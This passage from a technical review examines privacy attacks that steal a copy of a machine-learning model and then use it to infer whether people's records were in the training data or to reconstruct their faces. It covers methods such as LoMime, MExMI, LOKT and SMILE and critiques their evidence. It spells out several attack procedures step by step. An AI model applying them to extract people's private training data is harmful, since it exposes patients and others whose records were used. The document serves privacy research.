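| Distance between two faces | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Probabilities for 20 other people | 0.51 | 0.62 |

To use distances, the attacker sends all 1,225 pairs of a person's 50 photographs and averages the results. Training pulls photographs of the same person closer together, so the average distance tends to be smaller for people in the training set. The difference is too small to detect from one pair but can be detected in the average, just as the weak hints about Alice's record could add up in a copy.

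The failure on single photographs is compatible with the later results. Liew and Takahashi's attacks did not correct for how a network not trained on a given photograph would respond to it, and this correction is LiRA's main strength. Their services also reuse the original network's frozen layers, whereas a stolen copy is trained on the network's answers. Jagielski and colleagues' experiments are therefore closer to model stealing. But *FaceLeaks* raises a risk that single-record tests can miss. A hospital often has several radiographs of the same patient, and an attacker who wants to know whether that patient was in the training set does not need to know which radiographs the hospital used.

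### Later tests on language models

The closest replication is by Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They split a set of 11,000 instructions with answers into halves, trained target language models on one half, and used the other to train smaller copies by six distillation methods. They then ran seven membership attacks on each model. One, MoPe, is a white-box attack that alters the parameters slightly and measures how the loss changes. Another, which they call StableLM after the public model it uses, compares the attacked model's loss on a text with the public model's loss on it.

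| Target and copy | MoPe on the target (AUC) | StableLM on the target (AUC) | StableLM on the copy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, copied into GPT-2 Large | 0.61 | 0.98 | about 0.68 |
| OPT-2.7B, copied into OPT-1.3B | 0.92 | 0.96 | about 0.69 |

Measured by AUC, the attacks kept roughly 40% of their advantage over guessing when run on the copies. Zhang and colleagues describe the AUC on the copies as about 70% of that on the targets, which overstates how much leakage persisted because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. Much less of the advantage survived at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1% of members. Averaged over the seven attacks, the share of members found fell from 18% on GPT-2 XL to 1.6% on its copies, and from 37% on OPT-2.7B to 1.8%.

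Access to the copies' parameters did not strengthen the attacks. The StableLM attack was the strongest on the copies in both families, ahead of MoPe, which uses the parameters, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that MoPe's settings did not suit these models. None of the seven attacks used shadow copies, so one that does, such as End-to-End LiRA, might have found more membership information.

Larger copies leaked more membership information, with an average AUC of 0.61 for GPT-2 Large and 0.58 for GPT-2 Small. Copies trained only on text that the target had generated, which is all that many commercial services return, leaked more than most others at low false positive rates. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the generated text containing sentences from the private data.

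*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger leakage in a different form of distillation. The student writes its own answer to a question, and the teacher corrects its choice of each next token (a word or word fragment) using a confidential reference answer that the student never sees. Lu and colleagues had the finished student generate new answers and looked for tokens to which it assigned a higher probability than any of eight reference models trained without the record did. In one mathematics experiment, only 7% of the tokens met this condition.

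Lu and colleagues' attack had a mean AUC of 0.875 across fifteen students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming. The strongest existing attack on each student averaged 0.614, or 0.826 when they applied existing attacks to the same generated answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the student's generated answers instead of its loss on the reference answer. However, the students' training included the question from every private record, so part of the signal may come from the questions. A thief who has never seen the hospital's records could not train a copy this way.

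*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) compared twelve public pairs of teacher and student models and found similar overall attack accuracy for both. This is weak evidence about stolen models for two reasons. Cui and colleagues counted the teacher's training data as the student's too. They also took their non-members from texts published after the models' release, so an attack can score well by telling old texts from new ones.

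## Testing many records for membership on a copy

The likelihood ratio attack needs the target model's probability for each record, but some services return only a label. An attacker can still test for membership from labels alone, although the usual method takes thousands of queries per person. An attacker with a long list of people may therefore do better to steal the model first, because tests on the copy need no further queries to the service.

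### Measuring confidence with labels alone

The cheapest label-only test takes one query. The attacker guesses "member" if the target classifies the record correctly and "non-member" if it does not. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack because its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members depends only on the gap between the target's accuracy on training records and on other records:

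$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2} .$$

If the target correctly classifies every training record and about 60% of other records, the gap attack is right 70% of the time. The attack cannot tell a member from a non-member when the target classifies both correctly.

To do better, the attacker can measure how far a record lies from the decision boundary, meaning how small a change to the input is enough to change the label. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training records, so a long distance suggests membership. For logistic regression, the distance is as informative as the probability $p$ of the predicted class, since

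$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert} \log \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

In the earlier example with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$, the input (0, 0) has a probability of 62% and lies 0.22 from the boundary. The input (1, 0) has a probability of 92% and lies 1.12 away. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected deep networks to behave roughly the same way. Their attack sets $d(x) = 0$ for a record the target misclassifies and guesses "member" if $d(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

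One way to estimate the distance is to start from an input in a different class and move it along the boundary towards the record, checking the label at each step. A simpler way is to send many noisy versions of the record and count how often the label stays the same. For records with yes-or-no features, noise is added by flipping some of them. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested the noise method with 10,000 queries per record on four datasets: Location (places people visited), Purchase (shopping records), Texas (hospital records) and Adult (census records).

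| Dataset | Gap attack, one query | Noise attack, 10,000 queries | Attack using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72.1% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| Texas | 73.9% | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% |

On Adult, the noise attack did no better than the gap attack, and even using the probabilities improved on the gap attack by only about one percentage point. On the other three datasets, hiding the probabilities did little to protect the training set. It did force the attacker to make many queries, although an attacker may need fewer than 10,000. On CIFAR-10, about 2,500 queries were enough for walking along the boundary to match the best attack that used probabilities. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, also found that results levelled off at about 2,500 queries. On their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model,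 the average distance to the boundary was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members.

Distance from the boundary has the same weakness as the simple loss attack, because some records lie far from the boundary in any model. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li et al.) identifies this variation among records as one of two main problems with the method, along with the number of queries.

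### Moving the test to a local model

Li and Zhang had already tried to avoid querying the target for each candidate record, using what they call a transfer attack. The attacker takes a dataset from the same distribution as the target's training data, replaces its labels with the target's answers, and trains a local model on the result. The attacker then computes the local model's loss on each candidate record, using the record's true label, and guesses "member" if the loss is low. The attacker queries the target only to label the dataset.

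On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, the transfer attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack. Members had lower losses than non-members on the local model, even though it had trained on neither. On CIFAR-100 and a set of faces, the transfer attack did only about as well as the gap attack, which Li and Zhang attribute to the smaller datasets available for training the local model.

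The main obstacle for an outsider is getting enough data. In one experiment, Li and Zhang varied the attacker's dataset from 5,000 to 42,000 images for a target model trained on 7,000. Someone attacking a hospital would rarely have a larger set of suitable patient records than the hospital.

### LoMime

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime*, start with much less data and generate most of the queries from it. They adapt the query selection of *Marich* (2023), a label-only stealing method that picks informative inputs from a large public dataset. *Marich* had already used membership inference on its copies, though mainly to measure how closely they resembled the target. LoMime makes membership inference the purpose of the theft:

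1. The attacker labels a small auxiliary dataset by querying the target, and trains a first copy on it.
2. The attacker repeats each auxiliary record four times and randomly flips some features in each repetition. The chance of a flip is 10% for Location, 8% for Purchase and 0.5% for Texas, which changes about 45, 48 and 31 features per record.
3. The attacker keeps the altered records about which the current copy $g$ is least certain, as measured by the entropy $-\sum_k g(x)_k \log g(x)_k$. These records tend to lie near the copy's decision boundaries.
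4. The attacker narrows the selection twice, keeping half of the records each time. The first cut favours variety, and the second favours records close to those on which the copy and the target disagree most.
5. The attacker sends the remaining records to the target, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the copy. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the query budget runs out.
6. For each person on the list, the attacker measures the distance from that person's record to the copy's decision boundary.

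The attacker chooses the queries using only the copy, so this step sends no queries to the target model. The last step, testing the records for membership, also runs on the copy and sends none, however many records are on the list.

The targets were small networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Oksuz and colleagues trained the Location target on 1,600 records and the other two on 10,000 each. The last column below gives the AUC of the same label-only attack on the target itself.

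| Dataset | Queries | Fidelity | Attack accuracy on the copy | AUC on the copy | AUC on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1,000 | 0.474 | 59.7% | 0.590 | 0.892 |
| Location | 10,000 | 0.769 | 78.3% | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| Location | 100,000 | 0.913 | 88.3% | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Purchase | 10,000 | 0.592 | 56.3% | 0.566 | 0.873 |
| Purchase | 100,000 | 0.727 | 68.0% | 0.715 | 0.873 |
| Purchase | 1,000,000 | 0.962 | 85.0% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
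| Texas | 10,000 | 0.548 | 52.9% | 0.521 | 0.842 |
| Texas | 100,000 | 0.780 | 70.9% | 0.716 | 0.842 |
| Texas | 1,000,000 | 0.886 | 76.6% | 0.811 | 0.842 |

With the largest query budgets, the attack worked nearly as well on the copies as on the target models for Location and Purchase. On Texas, attacking the copy kept about 91% of the attack's advantage over guessing, measured by AUC. But even after a million queries, the attack identified fewer members on the Texas copy than on the target at low false positive rates. Oksuz and colleagues report single runs, so the slightly higher AUC on the Location copy than on its target is probably due to chance.

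### Problems with the evidence

For Purchase, the text of *LoMime* reports an accuracy of 85.0% and an AUC of 0.865 with the copy made from 100,000 queries, but its table gives those figures for a million queries. If the text were right, the attack would need only a tenth as many queries to achieve these results. The table is more plausible, since the 100,000-query copy agreed with the target on only 73% of inputs, and Oksuz and colleagues conclude that Purchase copies need a fidelity above 0.85 to be useful.

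The stated decision rule is also the reverse of the usual one. It classifies a record as a member if its distance from the boundary is at most $\tau$, so the records that the model classifies least confidently would count as members. On targets like these, that rule should do worse than guessing, and an AUC of 0.811 would become 0.189. The experiments therefore probably used the usual rule, and the error is likely only in the description.

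A more serious limitation is that Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted the targets. Each classified almost all its training records correctly but only 51% to 65% of other records. The gap attack, which needs one query per record, should then be right about 70% of the time on Location, 67% on Purchase and 74% on Texas. By that standard, the 100,000-query copies of the Purchase and Texas models were nearly useless. The attack using the million-query copy of the Texas model was only two or three percentage points more accurate than the gap attack, though its lead in AUC was larger, at 0.811 against 0.74. Membership is harder to infer when a model generalises well. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained on 1,000 images, the boundary attack was right only 57.8% of the time.

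LoMime also relies on an outside dataset about 10% of the size of the training set, so an attacker would need about 1,000 realistic patient records to attack a model trained on 10,000. Oksuz and colleagues suggest that the attacker could start from artificial records instead, but they expect this to take more queries and produce unrealistic inputs.

Finally, the attack does not use the copy's parameters, so LoMime provides no evidence that white-box access to the copy helps. The attacker could compute the copy's probabilities and gradients, but LoMime measures only how far a record must move before the copy's label changes. Li and Zhang found that the loss was the best of three signals from their local models, so LoMime may understate what a copy can reveal.

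### How many records justify a copy

Oksuz and colleagues compare their costs with the 10,000 queries per record that Choquette-Choo and colleagues used. On Purchase and Texas, the break-even point is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ queries for the copy}}{10{,}000 \text{ queries per record}} = 100 \text{ records},$$

or 1% of the training set. On Location, where 100,000 queries were enough, it is ten records. At the price of $0.10 per 1,000 queries that Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite, the million-query copy costs $100 and each direct test costs $1.

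These figures depend heavily on how many queries the direct attack needs. If 2,500 per record are enough, as on CIFAR-10, a copy that takes a million queries to build saves queries only when more than 400 records are tested. *OSLO* (Peng, Roh and colleagues, 2024) needs only one query per record and reports higher precision than earlier label-only attacks that used about 6,000. It uses local models to design a small change to the record, sends the altered record to the target, and checks whether the label stays the same, which is more likely for a member. Compared with this attack, the copy would save queries only after a million records, far more than the entire Purchase dataset (197,324) or Texas dataset (67,330) contains.

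*XposedMIA* (2026) presents another one-query attack, this one against services that explain their predictions. The attacker calibrates a threshold on a small dataset, then requests one explanation per record and infers membership from it.

Copying is therefore a good way to save queries only when compared with the older boundary attacks. Even so, the model's owner still never sees the records being tested.

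### Using membership guesses to steal a better copy

In LoMime, the attacker finishes the copy before testing any records. *MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) alternates between copying and testing, because a target's own training images make better queries than other images. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was stolen using a pool of 25,000 images, the copy's fidelity was 90.3% if none of the pool was in the training set and 92.3% if all of it was.

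The attacker has to guess which images in the pool are members. After a first round of queries, the attacker trains a copy and builds a membership test. In each later round, the attacker runs this test on the copy's outputs for the whole pool, discards the images that look like non-members, and sends the most informative of the rest to the target. The target returns probabilities, so the attacker can repeat the test on those. The attacker then retrains the copy, giving likely members five times as much weight as other images.

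When the queries run out, the attacker makes a final list of suspected members and also trains the copy on these images, without asking the target to label them. Xiao and colleagues found that the full method gave better membership guesses than versions that used such guesses only before or only after each round of queries.

With 16,000 queries, the method raised fidelity on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 94.1%. In its best result, 84.1% of the images it identified as members were in the training set, compared with 75.3% for a direct attack that queried the target on all 150,000 images in the pool.

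Both results depend on what was in that pool. It held the target's entire training set of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100,000 images from ImageNet. Every non-member therefore came from a different source than the members, and a test could do well merely by telling the two collections apart. The comparison with the direct attack is still informative because both attacks had this advantage, but the precision of 84.1% is little evidence that the attack could identify which of a hospital's patients were in a training set.

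Xiao and colleagues also varied the share of training images in the pool:

| Share of the pool from the training set | Fidelity without membership guesses | Fidelity with the full method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| 25% | 81.1% | 92.9% |
| 33% | 82.9% | 94.1% |

Without any training images, most of the benefit disappeared, and using the guesses only to filter the pool lowered fidelity to 74.2%. The need for training images matters less for membership inference than for ordinary model theft, since anyone who tests records for membership must already have those records. But an attacker whose list contains 20 of a hospital's 10,000 patients has far less training data than this experiment provided.

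### Stealing with generated data

*Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to collect data for training the copy. The attacker knows only what the target's classes mean and asks a generative model for examples of each. For CIFAR-10, an image generator produced 250 pictures per class. The attacker discards pictures that the target misclassifies and adds increasing noise to some of the others until the target's label changes, which produces more examples near the target's decision boundary. After removing outliers, the attacker trains the copy on the remaining examples.

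Here, unlike in LoMime, the copy serves as a shadow model. The attacker knows which generated pictures the copy trained on, and uses the copy's outputs to train a classifier that separates members from non-members. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target's outputs for the record being tested. With generated data, the attacker doesn't need to collect real data, but testing each person still requires a query to the target.

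Ye and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of baselines with white-box access, but their membership inference baseline uses only outputs, not the target's gradients or activations. The baseline attacker knows the target's architecture and has a mixture of its training and test data, without knowing which set each record came from. The attacker uses this information to train a better shadow model. Matching this baseline would therefore show that generated data can replace real data, but it would not show that a copy can replace white-box access.

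Even that parity is doubtful. The table compares the attack using generated data with the baseline:

| Target trained on | Fidelity of the copy | AUC, generated data | AUC, baseline | Members found at a 1% false positive rate, generated data | Members found at a 1% false positive rate, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 0.54 | 0.67 | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Skin cancer images | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 4.9% | 5.6% |
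| Film reviews | 86.7% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 3.6% | 5.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC was 0.54, about a quarter as far above guessing as the baseline's. Ye and colleagues also report an accuracy of 72.6% for this attack, which is hard to reconcile with that AUC. On an equal mix of members and non-members, 72.6% accuracy would normally imply an AUC of at least 0.73.

Using 256 shadow models instead of one raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 to 0.74 and the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate to 24.7%. This suggests that the weak results in the original comparison came largely from relying on a single copy, and that generated data may be good enough for much stronger output-based attacks.

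### When both steps succeed

A target that reveals a lot about its training records may be harder to copy. *ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen et al., 2022) tested membership inference and model stealing on 20 image classifiers, built from five architectures and four datasets. Stealing tended to be less successful on models where membership inference was more successful, with a correlation of −0.821. A ResNet-18 trained on pictures of clothing leaked little about membership, and its stolen copy agreed with it on 92.7% of images. When a ResNet-18 was trained on STL10, a small and varied collection of photographs, a white-box membership attack on it was right 91.1% of the time, but the stolen copy agreed with it on only 52.4% of images.

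Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. All 20 models classified their training images perfectly, but those trained on complex datasets did much worse on new images. This gap helps membership inference. It also means the target has memorised images the thief does not have, so a copy trained on other images behaves differently from the target.

Part of the correlation may come from measuring stealing by fidelity, or how often the copy agrees with the original. The clothing classifier classified 91% of test images correctly, so any other classifier with the same accuracy must agree with it on at least 82%, even if it isn't a copy. The STL10 classifier classified only 52% correctly, so a copy has to reproduce many of its mistakes to reach high fidelity. The thief also had fewer images for STL10, about 3,250 compared with 17,500 for clothing.

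LoMime's Texas results show that an attacker can overcome this difficulty, at least for a small network. The target classified 51.3% of test records correctly and its copy 51.2%, but they gave the same answer on 88.6%. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 37% of the records, so the copy reproduced more than three-quarters of the target's mistakes. Making the copy took a million queries, or 100 for every record in the training set.

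## Reconstructing faces through a copy

To infer membership, an attacker needs a copy whose confidence on individual records follows the target's. Model inversion can work with a much worse copy. In one experiment, a copy that recognised only 9% of test photographs still gave the attacker a useful starting point for reconstructing the faces of people in the target's training set.

Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed faces by adjusting pixels, but this gave only faint outlines when the recogniser had hidden layers. Most researchers now search among the outputs of an image generator instead, as *The Secret Revealer* did in 2020.

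### Searching among generated faces

The generator usually comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code $z$, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real photographs. After training on public photographs, the generator produces a realistic face from almost any latent code. The attacker doesn't need photographs of the people in the target's training set to train the GAN.

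To reconstruct the face of person $y$, the attacker looks for a latent code whose face the target model $f$ assigns to that person. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in this notation is

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; L_{\text{id}}\big(f(G(z)), y\big) + \lambda \, L_{\text{prior}}(z) .$$

The identity loss $L_{\text{id}}$ is low when the target is confident that the face belongs to person $y$. The second term is low when the face looks realistic, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the identity loss is

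$$\nabla_z L_{\text{id}} = J_G(z)^{\top} \, \nabla_x L_{\text{id}}\big(f(x), y\big) \Big|_{x = G(z)} ,$$

where $J_G(z)$ contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every number in the latent code. The attacker owns the generator and can compute $J_G$. The other factor is the input gradient of the target model, which requires the target's parameters. A copy has to supply a substitute for this one factor.

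The generator also makes direct black-box attacks more practical. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while a typical latent code has 512. An attacker who estimates the gradient by changing one number at a time therefore needs about 1,000 queries per step with the latent code, instead of about 300,000 with the pixels. This makes the advantage of copying the model first smaller than it was in the 2016 attack on a small face classifier.

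The search has several white-box versions. PPA (Plug & Play Attack) samples latent codes, optimises them and selects the best results, according to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026). Its generator was trained on FFHQ, a varied collection of 70,000 portraits. KEDMI and PLG-MI instead train a generator specifically for the attack, using the target's predictions.

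Almost all of this work measures success by attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a second recogniser, the evaluator, assigns to the intended person. The researchers train the evaluator on the target's private photographs. This measure has serious problems, but the main results all depend on it.

### LOKT: a copy made from labels

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) attacks recognisers that return only a person's label. Its method, LOKT, trains a copy of the recogniser from those labels and runs a white-box attack on the copy. *Robust Privacy* (2026) lists an earlier attack that also trained a local model and a generator together, but used the target's probabilities.

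The obvious way to make the copy is to send public photographs to the target and train on the labels it returns. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on a recogniser of 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using 30,000 CelebA photographs of other people as the public data. The white-box attack KEDMI was then only 5.87% accurate on the copy. They attribute the low accuracy to imbalance in the labels. Some of the 1,000 people resemble hardly anyone in the public photographs, so the target rarely returns their labels and the copy learns little about them. Rebalancing the data with altered versions of the photographs raised the accuracy to 9.60%.

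LOKT generates the missing examples. It uses a GAN with an additional classifier, which becomes the copy $g$, and repeats four steps:

1. The generator receives random numbers and the label $y$ of one of the 1,000 people, and produces a face.
2. The attacker sends the face to the target, which returns a label $\tilde{y}$. Early in training, $\tilde{y}$ is almost never the same as $y$.
3. The classifier learns to predict $\tilde{y}$ from the face, while the discriminator learns to tell generated faces from public photographs.
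4. The generator learns to produce faces that look real to the discriminator and that the classifier assigns to $y$.

Leaving out the terms for realism, the classifier and the generator minimise

$$L_g = -\log g\big(G(z, y)\big)_{\tilde{y}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_G = -\log g\big(G(z, y)\big)_{y} .$$

The classifier is trained on the label the target gives each generated face, even if the generator was meant to produce a different person. The target's labels provide no gradient for training the generator, so the gradient comes from the classifier. As the classifier improves, the generator gets better at producing faces that the target assigns to a chosen person, and these faces fill the gaps in the copy's training data. A copy made this way with the same architecture raised KEDMI's accuracy from 5.87% to 42.07%.

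For the main results, Nguyen and colleagues used the finished generator to produce about 500 faces per person, labelled them with the target model, and trained three larger networks on them. They then ran PLG-MI, a stronger white-box attack, on the three networks together. They compared this with BREP-MI, which attacks the target directly and also uses only labels. BREP-MI starts from a generated face that the target already assigns to the right person, checks the labels of faces generated from nearby latent codes, and moves away from the codes that give a different label.

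| Private photographs | Public photographs | White-box attack on the target | Same attack on the copies | Direct label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 1,000 people | CelebA, other people | 99.0% | 93.9% | 73.9% |
| CelebA, 1,000 people | FFHQ | 95.0% | 62.1% | 43.0% |
| FaceScrub, 200 people | FaceScrub, other people | 92.5% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| FaceScrub, 200 people | FFHQ | 89.1% | 53.7% | 37.3% |
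| PubFig83, 50 people | PubFig83, other people | 99.6% | 80.0% | 55.6% |
| PubFig83, 50 people | FFHQ | 100% | 94.4% | 72.8% |

All these targets share one architecture and take images of 64 by 64 pixels. The attack through copies beat the direct attack every time, and in the first row it came within about five percentage points of the white-box attack on the target. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the CelebA experiments using BREP-MI's own generator architecture. LOKT still scored 19 to 29 points higher, so a better generator does not explain its advantage.

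Using public photographs from a different collection weakened the attack on the copies much more than the white-box attack. On CelebA, replacing the public CelebA photographs with FFHQ lowered the white-box attack's score by 4 points and the score of the attack on the copies by 32. The generator was at a disadvantage in both cases, but a white-box attacker can still follow the target's exact gradient, while the copies learn only from the faces the generator produces. On PubFig83, however, FFHQ worked better, probably because the alternative set had only 5,693 photographs.

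The choice of white-box attack matters too. KEDMI, the older attack, reached 81.1% on the first CelebA target but 69.0% on the same three copies, below the direct attack's 73.9%. Even with excellent copies, an attacker using KEDMI would have done better with the direct attack.

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes LOKT as effectively transforming a label-only attack into a white-box one. LOKT does let the attacker use white-box tools, but the gradients come from copies of the target, and the table shows that the attacker can lose 5 to 35 points by using them instead of the target's own.

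### Comparison with ordinary model stealing

LOKT trains its copies specifically for inversion. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with DFMS-HL, a general method for stealing models from labels, by running PLG-MI on copies of the first CelebA target:

| Architecture of the copy | Copy made by DFMS-HL | Copy made by LOKT |
|---|---|---|
| LOKT's own classifier | 14.0% | 81.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 67.1% | 92.8% |

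Inverting a stolen DenseNet-161 works fairly well, though attacking the target directly still did better, at 73.9%. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often either kind of copy agreed with the target on real photographs, so LOKT's advantage could come from higher fidelity overall or from a better match on generated faces. The match on generated faces seems likely to matter, since LOKT's copies train on faces from the same generator that the attacker later searches.

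LOKT needed 12.66 million queries for this target. BREP-MI needed 17.98 million to attack 300 people, or about 60,000 per person. If BREP-MI's query count grows in proportion to the number of people, LOKT uses fewer queries only when the attacker wants more than about 210 faces. For a single victim, BREP-MI's direct attack would need about 1/200 as many queries as LOKT. With LOKT, though, the attacker can add victims later without further queries.

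### Why faces that convince the copy convince the target

An attack on the copy finds faces that the copy assigns to a given person with high probability. It succeeds against the target only if the target also assigns those faces to that person with high probability. Such agreement is surprising for LOKT, because the target returned labels without probabilities. A face that it barely assigned to Alice got the same label as one that it assigned to her with 99% confidence.

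Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the order in which neural networks learn. Earlier research on memorisation found that networks first learn simple patterns that fit many examples, and only later the exceptions. Among the generated faces that the target labels as Alice, some show her typical features clearly and others only vaguely. The target tends to assign the clear ones a high probability, and the copy learns them first, so its confidence rises fastest on them. By the end of training, most of the faces on which the copy is very confident are clear ones, and the target is confident about those too.

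To test this, they used a separate face recognition model to measure how far each generated face lay from the average for its label. They called the closest 70% easy and the rest hard. For a dozen people, they tracked the copy's confidence during training and found that it rose sooner on the easy faces. They also selected the faces to which the copy assigned a probability above 90%, drawing from 500,000 generated faces in its training data and 500,000 it had not trained on. The target was confident about most of the selected faces and assigned a low probability to only a few.

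This relationship only has to hold in one direction. The copy can fail to recognise many faces that the target recognises, as long as the search still finds one that both models recognise. Inversion can therefore work with copies that would be useless for membership inference, where the attacker has to test a particular record and can't substitute an easier one.

One weakness of the test is that it used faces drawn from the generator, whereas an inversion search looks for the faces on which the copy is most confident. The search may therefore find the rare faces on which the copy is confident but wrong.

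### Palms and irises

A more recent experiment suggests that this can happen often. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, ran LOKT and two direct attacks on a recogniser of 50 palms and another of 150 irises. They mainly studied how compressing a model affects inversion, so the recognisers in the table store their numbers with about 4 bits each. The palm recogniser was still 96% accurate and the iris recogniser 89%. The last column counts only images that both the target and the evaluator assigned to the intended palm or iris.

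| Target | Attack | Target agrees | Evaluator agrees | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palms | LOKT, through a copy | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Palms | BREP-MI, direct, labels only | 94% | 20% | 20% |
| Palms | Reinforcement learning, direct, probabilities | 64% | 28% | 28% |
| Irises | LOKT, through a copy | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| Irises | BREP-MI, direct, labels only | 97% | 61% | 61% |
| Irises | Reinforcement learning, direct, probabilities | 100% | 85% | 85% |

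The direct attacks clearly did better here. The target rejected at least 70% of the images that LOKT found using its copy, so high confidence under the copy was a poor predictor of the target's output.

Several differences from the original experiments could explain the reversal. The images were larger, at 224 by 224 pixels, and Nguyen and colleagues had seen lower success at 128 by 128, where LOKT reached 70.6% and BREP-MI 50.3%. For the palms, the generator had only 4,682 public images to learn from. Liu and Zhu used one copy instead of three, but that probably mattered little, since a single copy of the same type had reached 92.3% in the original work. Compression may also have contributed, but on the iris target it lowered the direct attacks' success by only about five points each. LOKT's success on small celebrity photographs is therefore weak evidence about how well it would work on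 other kinds of images, including medical ones.

Liu and Zhu also describe a case where a copy could be more convenient to attack than the target. They tried PLG-MI on two palm recognisers that used 8-bit integers. Rounding to an integer gives the same result for a whole range of inputs, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The input gradient was zero for one recogniser and unavailable for the other. A copy trained by the attacker with floating-point numbers has usable gradients. But an attacker who had the target's parameters could also run the network without rounding, so the gradient problem is an obstacle to one implementation of the white-box attack and doesn't show that a copy contains more information.

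### SMILE: a rough copy and a short direct search

*From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites $0.001 per query as the minimum price for commercial face recognition. At that price, LOKT's copy would cost about $12,700. The paper's own attack, SMILE, needs 3,500 queries for the first face and 1,000 for each additional face, but it requires the target's scores for every person instead of only a label.

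The targets were also more realistic: publicly available recognisers of thousands of people, which Li and colleagues did not train themselves. One is a ResNet50 trained on VGGFace2, a collection of photographs of public figures, and it distinguishes 8,631 people. The attack on it has four steps:

1. The attacker generates 2,500 faces and records the target's scores for all of them.
2. The attacker takes a face recogniser trained on other people, keeps most of it fixed, and trains new final layers on the target's answers.
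3. The attacker runs a white-box inversion attack on this copy to get a face for the chosen person.
4. Starting from that face, the attacker searches for a better one by querying the target about 1,000 times, using a method that needs no gradients.

The first step leaves most people without an example. Even if every generated face resembled a different person, 2,500 faces could cover only 29% of the 8,631 people. In practice, many of the faces are matched to the same few people. With a generator trained on CelebA, 88% of the people were not the target model's top prediction for any of the 2,500 faces, and with one trained on FFHQ, 84% were not. Generating 20,000 faces lowered these shares only to 66% and 54%.

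The copy can learn something about these people anyway, because each answer contains a score for everyone. A face that the target assigns to Bob may also get a slightly raised score for Alice. The student of Hinton and colleagues similarly learned to recognise the digit 3 from a teacher's answers to other digits. SMILE tries to make the most of such hints. It trains three sets of final layers, encourages them to disagree, and averages their predictions. It also gives less weight to faces of people who turn up often. If a person appears $n$ times among the target's ten highest scores, counted over all the answers, then a face assigned to that person gets the weight

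$$\frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9^{\,n+1}} .$$

For a person who appears once, this is 0.53. For one who appears 100 times, it is 0.10.

Keeping most of the copy's layers fixed is important with so few examples. When Li and colleagues retrained all the layers in a simpler version of the copy, its accuracy on private photographs fell from 2.6% to 0.4% with the CelebA generator. The full method reached 8.9% with the CelebA generator and 20.5% with the FFHQ generator. The target was right on 97% of test photographs. The two models could agree only where both were right or where the target was wrong, so they agreed on at most 12% of photographs with the CelebA generator and 23% with FFHQ.

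An attacker would learn almost nothing about membership from a copy with fidelity below 12%, but for inversion the copy only has to provide a better starting point than a random face.

### How much of SMILE's success comes from the copy

Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct the faces of 49 people from each model, including the VGGFace2 ResNet50, and measured the attacks' accuracy. The white-box attacks run on the attacker's own computer, so their model evaluations would incur no query fees.

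| Attack | CelebA generator | FFHQ generator | Queries for one person | Queries for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, white-box | 100% | 98% | 24,000 | 995,000 |
| Mirror, white-box | 63% | 82% | 120,000 | 1.1 million |
| SMILE, InceptionV1 copy | 44% | 69% | 3,500 | 52,500 |
| SMILE, EfficientNetB0 copy | 39% | 74% | 3,500 | 52,500 |
| RLBMI, direct | 43% | 63% | 80,000 | 4 million |
| Mirror, direct | 24% | 45% | 120,000 | 1.1 million |

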